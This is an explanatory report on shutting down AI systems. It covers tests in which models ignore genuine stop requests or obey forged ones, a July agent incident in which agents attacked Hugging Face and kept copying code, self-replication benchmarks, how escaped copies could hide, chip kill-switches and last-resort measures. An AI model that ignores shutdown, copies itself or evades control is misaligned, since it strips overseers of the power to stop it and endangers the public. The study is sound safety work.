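When models cannot check whether a request to stop is genuine, they tend either to ignore genuine requests or to obey fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely ignored a genuine request but stopped for most of the fake ones. Qwen never stopped for a fake request but ignored nearly half of the genuine ones. Claude Fable 5, which looks perfectly obedient in the first column, failed to stop almost a quarter of the time when it could not check the request.

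Unclear replies count as failures in the runs without a check but not in the main results, so a fair comparison requires adding the first two columns. Even then, six of the seven models did better with the check. DeepSeek did much worse, failing to stop in about 28 percent of cases with the check, compared with 7 percent without it. It may have had trouble with the more complicated procedure.

The solution is authentication, which means proving who sent the request. Biyani and colleagues had the operator sign the request digitally with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. The agent receives a short fingerprint of the public key in advance. The signature covers the request's wording, task and time, so an attacker cannot reuse an old request to stop a different task. A separate program checks the signature, because an agent checking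 it alone could make a mistake or misreport the result.

A model that can check whether a stop request is genuine will not necessarily do so. GPT-5.6 Sol checked only 7 percent of requests on the command-line tasks and stopped for nearly all of them. This did no harm in the main test, where every request was genuine, but a model that stops without checking could presumably also stop for a fake one. It would be safer for the surrounding program to check the signature and end the agent itself. The operator would also have to protect the secret key, since anyone who stole it could stop every agent that trusts it.

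### What a low rate means with many agents

Because developers run many agents at once, even a failure rate of a fraction of a percent can leave some running after being told to stop. Suppose an operator sends a stop request to 1,200 agents, about as many as used the second message board in the July incident. If each agent independently fails to stop with probability p, an expected 1,200 × p agents will continue. The chance that all 1,200 stop is (1 − p)^1,200.

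| Failure rate per agent | Agents expected to continue | Chance that all 1,200 stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 0.4 | 70% |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 30% |
| 0.33% | 4 | 2% |
| 3.6% | 43 | Practically zero |

GPT-5.6 Sol disobeyed in 0.03 percent of the software-bug tests and 0.33 percent of the command-line tests. The average for all seven models on the command-line tests was 3.6 percent. Claude Fable 5 did not disobey in any of its 3,000 command-line tests, but its true rate could still be about 0.1 percent, and the real uncertainty is larger because the tests reused the same 50 tasks.

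Agents running the same model in similar situations will also tend to fail together. Qwen disobeyed 27 percent of stop requests that cited a production emergency and 2 percent of those that cited a cancelled task. If failures cluster, the expected number of agents still running doesn't change, but the operator would more often see every agent stop and occasionally see a large group continue.

A few remaining agents may be enough to do serious harm. In July, after most of the agents attacking Hugging Face had stopped, the rest went on to copy source code. If agents ignored requests to stop at random, 0.33 percent of the time, the four expected to ignore the first request would almost certainly obey a second. But an agent that has decided its task comes first may well ignore the second request too, and then the operator has to find and end the program that runs it.

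## Can a system still be switched off once it runs in many places?

A developer can still switch off a system if the developer or a cooperating partner controls every computer holding the weights. If somebody steals the weights, or a model copies itself to outside machines, people have to find the copies first. If the developer has published the weights, nobody can stop every copy. Engineers have proposed AI chips that would let governments shut down systems more widely, but building them and replacing the chips now in use would take years.

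### Who can stop each copy

A test on the developer's own computers is the easiest to stop. An engineer ends the processes, which should take minutes once somebody gives the order. In July, most of OpenAI's delay came before anyone gave that order.

A commercial product may run in many data centres, but customers' requests usually pass through servers the developer controls, so the developer can cut off outside users within minutes. Shutting down every copy takes longer because staff may be using other versions for research. OpenAI found one such version six days after reporting that all such work had ended. If a cloud company owns the data centres, it can also suspend the developer's account. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) rates 20 ways of controlling AI through hardware and counts account suspension among those that already work.

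Sometimes a customer or cloud partner runs the model on computers that the developer cannot reach. Miller and Swift (2026) report in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude* that Anthropic told a U.S. appeals court it loses access to Claude once the Pentagon deploys it. Ramasamy wrote in a declaration for the company that its staff could not log in to a military system to disable the model. *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026) adds that even updates need approval from the government and its cloud provider.

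Anthropic had a reason to stress its lack of control, because it was fighting the government's decision to label it a supply chain risk, Newsday reported. But its description is plausible for a classified network. If Anthropic discovered that this model was dangerous, it would have to persuade the Pentagon, its opponent in court in April, to shut it down.

A thief can run stolen weights without the developer's permission, on computers the developer cannot access. Models with published weights are even harder to shut down. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that a developer cannot repair weaknesses in a model it no longer hosts. For the same reason, the developer cannot shut the model down. A website can remove the files, but copies people have already downloaded keep working.

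The times in this table are rough estimates and start when somebody decides to stop the system.

| Where the weights are | Who can stop the system | What they do | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test on the developer's computers | The developer's staff | End the processes | Minutes |
| A product in many data centres | The developer or its cloud company | Refuse requests, then end every copy | Minutes for customers, perhaps days for the last copy |
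| A partner's computers | The partner | End the processes | Minutes, after the partner agrees |
| Stolen or self-copied weights | Whoever controls each machine | Find each copy, then disconnect or wipe the machine | Days or longer, perhaps never for all copies |
| Published weights | Each person who runs them | End their own copies | No prospect of stopping all copies |

### How much hardware a copy needs

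Some people expect an escaped model to be easy to find because large models need a lot of hardware, while others expect it to hide on rented or scattered computers. Some arithmetic helps to judge both claims.

Suppose a model has one trillion parameters, which are the numbers that make up its weights, and each takes up one byte. The weights then fill 1,000 gigabytes. An accelerator, a chip specialised for AI, might have 141 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs

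**1,000 / 141 ≈ 7.1, or eight accelerators.**

That leaves 128 gigabytes of working memory for the text the model is processing, and a busy service would need more. Engineers can also store each parameter in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. The table compares these models with one of 27 billion parameters. Its figures exclude working memory and are based on an internet connection of 100 megabits per second.

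| Model | Size of the weights | Accelerators with 141 GB | Gaming cards with 24 GB | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trillion parameters, one byte each | 1,000 GB | 8 | 42 | 22 hours |
| One trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 GB | 4 | 21 | 11 hours |
| 27 billion parameters, one byte each | 27 GB | 1 | 2 | 36 minutes |

Copying the largest model takes about 20 hours, the same figure as in the first section's example, so monitors have a fair chance to notice. A connection ten times faster would cut the copying time to about two hours.

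A server with eight accelerators draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as a home charger for an electric car. Ansari describes ways of finding much larger installations from their electricity use or heat. Software can also recognise AI training in a cooperative data centre with 95 percent accuracy, but nobody has tested it systematically against people who disguise their work. These methods suit training runs, which can occupy thousands of chips, but a copied model running on one rented server would look like a cloud company's ordinary business.

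Running the model on scattered home computers is possible but slow. If 42 gaming cards in different homes each hold part of the model, the data for every token must pass through all of them in turn. At 50 milliseconds per step, each token takes 2.1 seconds and a 1,000-token answer takes 35 minutes. The network could work on many answers at once, but an agent that had to react quickly to defenders would be at a serious disadvantage. The model would also stop whenever one of the computers went offline, unless another held the same part.

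*Can we just pull the plug?*, from the online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests that an escaped AI might work out how to run much smaller copies of itself on stolen computers. A smaller copy would probably be less capable, and making it would take computing power. But AISI notes that the cost of building a system with a given level of ability has fallen quickly, so the size of capable systems will be less of a safeguard over time.

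For now, a very large model that escaped would most likely need a proper server, rented or stolen. A cloud company can shut off a rented server in minutes once it knows which customer to look for. But a customer turned away by one company can go to another, or split the work among several.

### Can models copy themselves?

In controlled tests, AI systems can copy themselves, at least onto badly protected computers. AISI's *RepliBench* measures the abilities a model would need to spread on its own: obtaining its weights, getting money or computing power, setting up a copy, and keeping that copy running where people can't reach it. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, while by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60 percent of the time on the same 11.

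Models did best at obtaining computing power. They were weaker at setting up copies and keeping access to the machines, and in the original tests none of them got past a simulated identity check. AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could spread in the real world, or that it would try to.

In 2026, Palisade Research, whose shutdown tests the previous section described, tested whether an agent could break into a computer, transfer a model's files and start a working copy there. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 percent of attempts and GPT-5.4 in 33 percent. A Qwen model with 27 billion parameters, small enough to run on one high-end processor, also succeeded in 33 percent. In one run, it spread across computers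 in four countries in 2 hours and 41 minutes after a single prompt. The best success rate a year earlier was 6 percent, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves*.

Palisade had planted security flaws in the target computers, and real networks often have monitoring that these lacked. Claude and GPT installed copies of Qwen rather than of themselves, because their own weights are not public. If a commercial model did the same thing outside a test, its developer could stop the model, but the Qwen copies would keep running.

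In *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, Landymore reports a warning from Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, that people will soon be unable to stop a rogue AI because it could copy itself to thousands of computers. Experts who spoke to Live Science for *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks. Hardware limits are a reason for some caution about Ladish's claim. Few badly protected computers have eight idle accelerators, so the results apply much better to small models than to the most capable ones.

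Whether people could shut down a spreading population depends on how fast they remove copies. Suppose each copy makes *r* new ones per hour, and defenders then remove a share *d* of the total. The population changes every hour by a factor of

**(1 + r) × (1 − d).**

If every copy makes one more each hour, a single copy becomes 1,024 in ten hours, and defenders have to remove more than half of all copies every hour to shrink the population. If a copy needs ten hours to make another (*r* = 0.1), removing just over 9 percent an hour is enough. If defenders removed 20 percent an hour at that slower copying rate, then after 54 hours only about one of 1,000 copies would be left. They would still have to find that one, because it could start the process again.

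Defenders will find the poorly hidden copies first, and the rest will be harder to remove. In METR's 2024 analysis of this threat, Clymer, Wijk and Barnes found no decisive barrier to a large population of self-spreading agents, and concluded that competent agents could probably hide most of their computers from the authorities. Much depends on how competent the agents are, and in 2025 AISI found that models were bad at keeping hold of machines, among other things. But those results are more than a year old, and models have become much better at hacking since.

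### Chips that need a licence

If finding every copy is too hard, governments could try to control the chips instead. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes that each AI chip for data centres contain a security module that blocks the chip unless it has an up-to-date licence from the manufacturer or a regulator. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which a licence covers a fixed amount of computation. Once the chip has used it up, it shuts down or slows until the operator gets a new licence.

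If chips need a renewable licence to run, officials can stop one without finding it by refusing to renew its licence. A stolen model running on that chip eventually stops too, but how soon depends on how long licences last. If a licence lasts 30 days and officials decide to stop a chip at a random moment, the chip will run for another 15 days on average. That is more than enough time for an agent that needs 20 hours to copy itself elsewhere. One-hour licences would be fast enough, but then an hour's failure in the licensing system could stop every chip that depended on it. Nitzberg's proposal for a keep-alive message every minute makes this risk much greater.

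Attack-resistant versions of the chips do not exist yet. CNAS estimated that leading firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop them, and Ansari allows another four years for enough of them to come into use. If serious work began now, the switch would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

Changing the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, would be quicker. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) argues that some existing chips could support licences within a year. Someone with physical access to a chip could still defeat its licence, though the attack might require expensive equipment and be hard to repeat on thousands of chips. Licences are therefore good protection against a company that wants to train a huge model in secret, but weaker against a thief who needs only eight chips to run one copy.

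*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes making tampering harder by spreading thousands of small security blocks across each chip, so that an attacker could not succeed by disabling just one part. By Ansari's figures, 10,000 of these blocks would take up less than 1 percent of a current AI chip. An attacker might instead forge licences, a danger that *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) acknowledges.

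The chip maker Nvidia rejects any kill switch in chips. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* lists medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic-management systems among the equipment that runs on its chips. This is a good argument against putting a switch in every chip, but CNAS wants licences mainly for data-centre chips. That would exclude most scanners, though not hospital software that runs in a data centre.

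The political objection is probably harder to answer. Only a few countries make the most advanced chips and the equipment used to make them, so few governments would have to agree to build in the switch. But every country that buys the chips would depend on whoever issues the licences. Ansari expects many states to find this unacceptable. A group of countries could share the power to refuse a licence, but nobody has worked out the details, and a group would act more slowly.

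American lawmakers are considering a more modest measure, the Chip Security Act, which would help to locate chips but not stop them. It would require exported AI chips to have some means of checking whether they have been diverted to forbidden destinations. Rehman (2026) reports in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Congress was negotiating the act as part of the annual defence bill, with the final text due in December. The Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act* quotes a clause that bars reading the bill as requiring a kill switch.

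The debate over that bill is also a reason to be careful with claims that chip controls cannot work. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking rules "potentially infeasible" in March. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who supports the bill, later said that representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, had told him they could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that they put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not confirm his account.

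### Measures of last resort

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers three options for the United States to act alone and at short notice if a catastrophically dangerous AI had spread, or was about to spread, around the world.

The most destructive option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground so that their electromagnetic pulses damage electronics. One explosion produces a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. Even then, the effect on data centres is uncertain, because a windowless building with metal siding weakens the field tenfold. The pulses could cripple the power grids that people would need to fight back, and other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate. Vermeer considers it extremely unlikely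 that all the conditions for using this option would hold.

Shutting down the internet would slow an AI's spread and make it harder for its copies to coordinate. One way is to disrupt the system that directs traffic between networks, but the United States would have to control nearly all the largest network companies, many of them foreign. Another is to switch off the servers at the top of the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine of them in the United States. Most lookups would fail after about a day, but an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.

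Cutting physical connections would be more robust, but there are more than 1,000 exchange points where networks meet and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables, along with satellites and private links. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and key groups of cables could disrupt most traffic without stopping all of it. An internet shutdown would contain the AI without removing it, and people would have to organise the removal without the internet. The shutdown would also disrupt banks, public safety services and industrial control systems.

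The third option is to release other software against the AI. One kind would spread from computer to computer and use up the processing power the AI needs, and another would find and delete copies of the AI. Vermeer thinks these tools are more likely to work than the other options, partly because the deletion software could use whole data centres while the escaped AI would have to find whatever machines it could. But the tools are speculative, and software independent enough to defeat the AI might itself be hard to control.

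He concludes that none of these options is likely to be reliable, that governments should plan together before a crisis, and that preventing such a crisis is essential. This seems right for an AI that has already spread worldwide, but he deliberately left out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. As long as the most capable models need proper servers, these measures could help a lot. They would work best if cloud companies and governments had already agreed how to share information about suspicious customers and who would act on it.

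### When people depend on the system

Even when a developer can stop every copy, doing so may cause harm. AISI reports that companies are increasingly building AI agents into critical infrastructure. Anthropic says U.S. defence and security agencies use Claude extensively for "mission-critical applications" such as operational planning. If a hospital uses a model to check medicine doses, or a power company uses one to balance its grid, a sudden shutdown could injure people.

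The less harm a shutdown would do to users, the weaker the evidence needed to justify it. Suppose a model might cause $1 billion of damage if it keeps running, and an abrupt shutdown would cost its users $50 million. Comparing only these costs, managers should stop the model if they put the chance of the damage above 5 percent. If preparation cut the cost of a shutdown to $5 million, the threshold would fall to 0.5 percent, so they could justify stopping the model earlier.

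A provider can prepare for a shutdown by keeping a weaker model ready as a replacement, one that people have used long enough to trust. In an emergency, the provider stops the dangerous model and sends its customers' requests to the weaker one. The provider and its important customers have to choose the replacement in advance, adapt their instructions to it and rehearse the switch. They may also need extra staff on call, since the weaker model will make more mistakes. Regulators could require such arrangements for essential services, much as they require hospitals to have backup power, but not for uses that can wait, such as tutoring.

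The replacement may not need much spare hardware, because stopping the dangerous model frees its chips. More seriously, the replacement may have the same fault. Developers often train successive models on similar data and run them on the same systems, so an attacker who took over those systems could interfere with both. In July, agents powered by another OpenAI model used key material left over from the earlier activity. A provider could reduce this risk by running the replacement on separate computers with separate passwords, but that would add back some of the hardware cost.

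The weaker model may also be unable to do the job, especially if the customer relies on abilities that only the newest model has. Staff who used to do the work may have left or lost practice. Such a customer needs a way to keep running at reduced capacity. A hospital, for example, could postpone routine operations and keep its emergency department open.

Licensed chips could make it harder to replace a dangerous model. A regulator that stopped all the chips in a data centre would also prevent the replacement model from running there. To keep essential services going, the regulator would have to leave some chips licensed and make sure that the dangerous model could not run on them.

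## Did people stop dangerous processes in time in past accidents?

In three of the four cases below, people stopped a dangerous process too late, and in two of those three they had a warning more than an hour before most of the damage. In the fourth, staff shut down the largest fuel pipeline in the United States about 70 minutes after one of them found a ransom note. Each case led to official investigations or hearings, so outsiders know more about these decisions than about most decisions inside AI companies.

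### Two restarts in Michigan

On Sunday, July 25, 2010, a crude oil pipeline called Line 6B burst in a wetland near Marshall, Michigan. Its owner, Enbridge, ran the pipeline from a control centre in Edmonton, Canada, and did not discover the rupture for more than 17 hours. The U.S. National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB)'s accident report, *Enbridge Incorporated Hazardous Liquid Pipeline Rupture and Release* (2012), reconstructs what the control room staff knew almost minute by minute.

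The pipe burst at 5:58 p.m., while the operator was finishing a planned shutdown that would keep the line off for 10 hours. Three alarms appeared at once. Within five minutes, software that compares the oil entering the line with the oil leaving it also raised a leak alarm. The operator asked the analyst in charge of that software, who blamed column separation, a bubble of vapour in the pipe that produces similar readings. Then the leak alarm cleared by itself, as these alarms do once the oil stops flowing, and the operator stopped worrying. Enbridge's procedures required an immediate shutdown and emergency notifications after three signs of a leak. The line was already shutting down, but nobody made the notifications.

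Up to this point the mistake had done limited harm, because the pumps were off. The crew that took over that evening did not hear about the leak alarm. They started the line at 4:04 a.m., and the alarm was back by 4:12.

Enbridge's rules required a crew to shut the line down if it could not resolve a suspected column separation within ten minutes. The crew kept pumping for about an hour, using an unapproved draft procedure that allowed more time. Pressure beyond the Marshall pumping station hardly rose. The operator told a colleague that either the line had drained during the shutdown "or else I'm leaking".

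After the crew stopped, the analyst on duty said the alarm was false, and the on-call supervisor agreed to another attempt. It lasted half an hour and was no more successful. At the end of the shift, the operator said, "Something about this feels wrong." The next crew asked a regional manager whether to send someone to walk along the pipe. Residents had been phoning the emergency number about a strong smell since 9:25 the previous evening, but firefighters had looked for natural gas, found none and left without calling Enbridge. The manager advised against sending anyone because a rupture would smell and, as far as he knew, nobody had phoned.

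At 11:17 a.m., a gas company worker called Enbridge to report oil running into a creek. A minute later, Enbridge was closing the valves on either side of the break.

The two restarts accounted for 81 percent of the 843,444 gallons (about 3.2 million litres) that spilled. During the first restart, the crew pumped about 396,000 gallons an hour. If they had stopped after ten minutes, as the rule required, and left the line off, they would have added about 66,000 gallons to the 160,000 that had leaked or would leak anyway. The spill would have been a little over a quarter of its actual size. By October 2011, Enbridge estimated that the response and cleanup cost $767 million.

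The NTSB found that Line 6B's operators had the final authority to halt the flow, without fear of punishment. They deferred instead to the analyst, whose job was only to judge whether an alarm was valid. He also blamed the alarm on column separation, a vapor gap in the oil, and suggested pumping harder to fix it. His colleagues didn't look for another explanation, though they could have found reasons to doubt his. Column separation usually occurs where a pipeline changes height, and the land around Marshall is fairly flat. Old records would also have shown that leak alarms on Line 6B were rare.

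### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, lost more than $460 million on August 1, 2012, because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission described what happened in a settlement, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

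The program, called a router, split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out. It ran on eight servers. A technician installing new software missed one, which still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused the setting that had once switched the old function on. The old function was supposed to stop trading once a customer's order was complete, but a change in 2005 had disconnected the part that counted how much of the order had been filled. When orders arrived with the setting switched on, the eighth server kept trading after they were filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, roughly 1,500 a second.

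Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. Starting at 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails that mentioned the router and named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

Once trading began, senior staff at Knight saw a very large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. The monitoring screen did not show them the limit, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not block orders. An automatic link between the limit and the router would have stopped the trading. Knight already had something similar for some strategies in one of its trading groups.

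Knight had no procedure for halting the router and no guidance on when to disconnect it, so its engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working properly. This made the problem worse, because those servers then began to run the old function too.

This repair shows why it is often better to stop a system before diagnosing it. Engineers who change a running system they do not yet understand may change the wrong part, but they can disconnect it without knowing the cause of the problem. Knight lost an average of about $10 million per minute of trading, so ten minutes spent looking for the fault cost around $100 million. Disconnecting the router would have inconvenienced customers and lost Knight some business that morning, but it would probably have cost far less.

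### Piper Alpha and its neighbours

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, joined by pipelines to other platforms. At about 22:00 on July 6, 1988, it exploded after workers started a pump that was still under maintenance. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, along with two members of a rescue boat's crew.

The first explosion did not destroy the Piper Alpha platform. *Piper Alpha Lessons for Life Cycle Safety Management* (Sylvester-Evans, 1990) describes how the pipe that brought gas from the Tartan platform failed twenty minutes into the fire, and a fireball more than 150 metres across engulfed Piper Alpha. The Loss Prevention Bulletin, a journal for chemical engineers, estimates that gas initially escaped at about 3 tonnes a second. A second gas line burst at about 22:50, and a third, which led to the Claymore platform, burst at about 23:20.

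The Tartan and Claymore platforms kept producing after the fire began on Piper Alpha. Their operators could stop production, but Piper Alpha's manager had no direct control over them, according to BTW Media. The explosions also cut communications between the platforms, which delayed the shutdowns. The operators had no rehearsed rules for a disaster on a neighboring platform, and the people best placed to know how bad the fire was couldn't order them to stop. Similarly, in July 2026, Hugging Face could see the attack on its servers, but only OpenAI could end the tests behind it.

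A faster decision would have helped only partly. The engineering blog moonmetrix argues that closing the oil lines between the platforms would probably have made a difference. But the neighbouring platforms could not have burned off enough gas from the gas lines in the time available, and stopping the supply does little about a large amount of gas already in the pipe. Similarly, shutting down an AI agent does nothing about passwords it has already passed to other agents.

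The decision that most affected the gas came years earlier, when managers rejected isolation valves on the seabed that could have held back much of it. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, later told a conference that they had rejected the valves as impractical, Energy Voice reported. The managers had also received reports that a fire of this kind would be "almost impossible to fight".

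### Colonial Pipeline stops without waiting for proof

Colonial Pipeline carries petrol, diesel and jet fuel from the Gulf Coast to New York Harbor, and supplies about 45 percent of the fuel used on the U.S. East Coast. Shortly before 5:00 a.m. on May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note on one of its office computers. A criminal group called DarkSide had locked the company's files and demanded money to unlock them.

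The employee told the control room supervisor, who ordered a halt. Blount (2021), then the chief executive, told a House committee in *Testimony of Joseph Blount* that staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles of pipeline were off. He said every employee had the authority to stop work if they believed the system's safety was at risk.

The supervisor did not know whether the attackers had reached the computers that control the pipeline, which are separate from the office network, and stopped the line in case they had. At a Senate hearing the day before, Blount had defended this choice by saying that even a "one percent chance" that they had would have been reason enough. The published record of that hearing, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, 2022), also describes the effects of the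 shutdown. The line did not begin to return to full service until the following Wednesday evening. Nearly 16,000 petrol stations ran out of fuel, by one senator's figure, and some drivers filled garbage bags with petrol. Colonial paid a ransom of $4.4 million, partly in the hope of restarting sooner.

When Blount testified a month later, investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had reached the pipeline's controls, so the shutdown may have been unnecessary. That does not make it a mistake, because at 5:30 on the morning of the shutdown nobody knew how the attackers had got in or how far they had gone, and the company needed days to find out.

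The decision to stop is easier to defend than Blount's one percent figure. By the previous section's arithmetic, a one percent chance of harm justifies a stop only if the harm would be at least 100 times as bad as the stop. Five days without most of this fuel is already very bad, so the harm would have to be enormous. But the chance must have looked much higher than one percent to a supervisor who had just learned that criminals were inside the company's network. The account may also be biased, because it comes from the company's own chief executive, who was answering criticism of its security.

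### Why one stop was quick

Times in the table start from the first sign of trouble on the day of the accident. For Piper Alpha, the table covers the neighbouring platforms, because only their crews could still shut anything down.

| Case | First sign | Who could stop it | What decided the matter | Time until the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enbridge | Pressure alarms, 5:58 p.m. | Any operator of the line | The crew accepted a harmless explanation | 17 hours 20 minutes |
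| Piper Alpha's neighbours | First explosion, about 22:00 | Each platform's own operators | Lost communications and no rehearsed rules | Delayed; the first gas line burst after 20 minutes |
| Knight Capital | Automatic e-mails, 8:01 a.m. | No clear procedure | Staff tried to repair the running system | About 2 hours 15 minutes, including 45 minutes of trading |
| Colonial Pipeline | Ransom note, just before 5:00 a.m. | Any employee | The supervisor did not wait for proof | About 70 minutes |

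In these cases, people did not stop sooner when stopping was less disruptive. Colonial's staff were the quickest to order a shutdown, even though it disrupted fuel supplies along much of the US East Coast. Enbridge's crew only had to leave a pipeline off after it had been shut down, but they restarted it.

By a rough calculation, the second restart in Michigan was a bad risk to take. The cleanup cost about $900 for each gallon spilled. If the line was leaking and another run spilled 100,000 gallons, the extra cost would be around $90 million, assuming that costs rise in proportion. Enbridge lost $13.2 million in revenue from the accident, and the line stayed closed until September, so a day without it cost at most about $0.4 million. Waiting a day for someone to inspect the pipe was therefore worthwhile if the chance of a leak was above half a percent, and the operator had already said that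 a leak was one of two possibilities.

The crew's supervisor thought they could either call the alarms a leak or call them column separation and try again. The crew asked which explanation was more likely, then acted as if it were certain. Colonial's supervisor, by contrast, acted because the worse explanation was possible. I don't think better judgement explains all of the difference, because Colonial's procedures also favoured that response.

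Colonial's employees had plenty of practice in deciding to stop, but little experience of stopping the whole pipeline. Blount told the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs that the company trained them to respond to any hazard, even an extension cord that someone might trip over. The whole pipeline had been off only once before, for a couple of hours at the start of 2000.

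Enbridge's operators also practised, in yearly simulated leaks. But they trained individually, without the analysts and supervisors, and instructors played their colleagues. Nobody had rehearsed the teamwork that failed in the accident, when a whole team deferred to one expert. The NTSB compared this with a 1990 runway collision in Detroit, where a captain just back from a long absence let his first officer navigate. It recommended that control-room staff train as teams, as airline crews do.

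The sign at Colonial was also much clearer. A ransom note has no harmless explanation, whereas Enbridge's alarms had one that had often been right before. But a clear sign may come late. By the time DarkSide's note appeared, the attackers had already copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours, and the shutdown could not undo that. An AI agent that copies its own weights has no reason to announce it. Developers should expect signs more like Enbridge's, which a tired crew can explain away.

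Where a way to stop existed, using it took little time. Enbridge closed its valves within minutes of the phone call, and Colonial shut down its whole system in 15 minutes. Nearly all of the delay at Enbridge, and about 55 of the 70 minutes at Colonial, came before anyone began the shutdown. A faster off switch would therefore have made little difference to either company, though Knight badly needed one.

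### How people come to accept warnings

Enbridge adopted its ten-minute rule after a 1991 spill at Grand Rapids, Minnesota. One operator told investigators that by 2010 staff had become used to exceeding it. They often attributed leak alarms to column separation, which they fixed by pumping more oil, and this could take longer than ten minutes. Managers still relied on the rule and were confident that any leak would stay small, because they believed no crew would pump for long into a line that might be leaking. Having the rule may have been worse than having none, because it reassured managers even though it didn't restrain the crews.

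The NTSB explains this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after launch in 1986, killing all seven crew members. Hot gas had damaged seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights, but the shuttle had returned safely each time. Engineers and managers gradually came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, which Vaughan called the normalisation of deviance.

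The NTSB stresses the broken rules, while Vaughan puts more weight on people who followed NASA's procedures and widened what counted as acceptable with each flight. Her account is more worrying for AI companies, because an auditor who checks whether staff obeyed the rules would find nothing wrong. A developer also breaks no rule when it decides to treat a certain kind of alert as normal behaviour in a hacking test.

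Experience doesn't correct the habit of explaining away alarms, because real ruptures are rare. If one leak alarm in 1,000 is a real rupture, a crew that explains away 50 alarms has a 95 percent chance of being right every time (0.999⁵⁰). Its members will sincerely report that the alarms mean nothing and that the rule wastes oil and time. Few of the people who handled Line 6B that night had experienced a rupture, and the NTSB considered their first assumption natural.

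Companies can also learn too little from a warning they do take seriously. In October 2011, ten months before its large loss, Knight left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised Knight for preventing only a repeat of the same fault instead of checking whether it could stop bad orders from any source. OpenAI made a similarly narrow fix in early July 2026, when it repaired a single service.

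The managers of Piper Alpha had received written warnings and understood what an explosion would do. Cullen criticized them because they "failed to accept" that it could happen to them. More information would probably not have helped, but a requirement to install the seabed valves might have.

OpenAI's 30-minute rule closely resembles Enbridge's, and staff could gradually stop following it for the same reason if most pauses turn out to be unnecessary. The company could watch for this by recording how often staff let a flagged activity run past the limit, and why. A rising count would be visible long before an accident. Enbridge's managers either had no such count or did not look at it, and they continued to believe in their ten-minute rule.

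### How far the comparison with AI holds

Several writers on AI have borrowed ideas from older industries. Feldgoise and colleagues draw on refineries, and O'Brien and colleagues draw on Toyota's stop cord, which is much like Colonial's authority to stop work. Nitzberg and Vermeer are more doubtful, but their doubts are about the switch itself. There are also reasons to be careful about drawing lessons about people from the accidents.

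Four famous cases can't show how often people stop in time, because inquiries are mostly about failures. If control rooms make 1,000 decisions about whether to stop and get 997 right, investigators will write about the other three. The true rate may therefore be much higher than one in four. Congress examined Colonial's shutdown only because it emptied petrol stations. A stop that prevents a disaster with little disruption rarely leads to a hearing, and may even be recorded as a false alarm.

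Investigators also know the outcome, which makes the right explanation look more obvious than it was at the time. This is a good reason to distrust sweeping claims about human nature based on such cases. It is a much weaker reason to doubt findings within a single case, such as how much oil Enbridge pumped after its own rule required it to stop.

A more basic difference is that a pipeline does not resist being shut down. The gauges at Marshall correctly showed almost no pressure all night. A mismatch between the leak software and some closed valves did mislead the crew, but it was accidental. An AI system might deliberately produce misleading evidence or supply the comforting explanation itself. Conitzer's timing problem doesn't arise with a pipeline either, because the valves don't become harder to close as more oil escapes. People failed to act on accurate gauges, so they will probably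 do worse against a system that is trying to mislead them.

The comparison fits OpenAI's July 2026 incident quite well, however, because the known delays came from people, not from agents resisting shutdown. On June 27 the responders had the correct explanation, unlike Enbridge's crew, but they still did not stop.

Speed is another difference, though it depends on the system. Colonial's staff decided faster than anyone else in these cases, but they still took longer to shut down the pipeline than Knight took to lose $460 million. Even a well-trained crew with full authority may be too slow to stop software that causes damage in minutes, which is why exchanges and nuclear reactors have automatic shutoffs. But the break-in at Hugging Face lasted for days and followed weeks of warning signs, and at that pace the quality of the decision matters far more than its speed.

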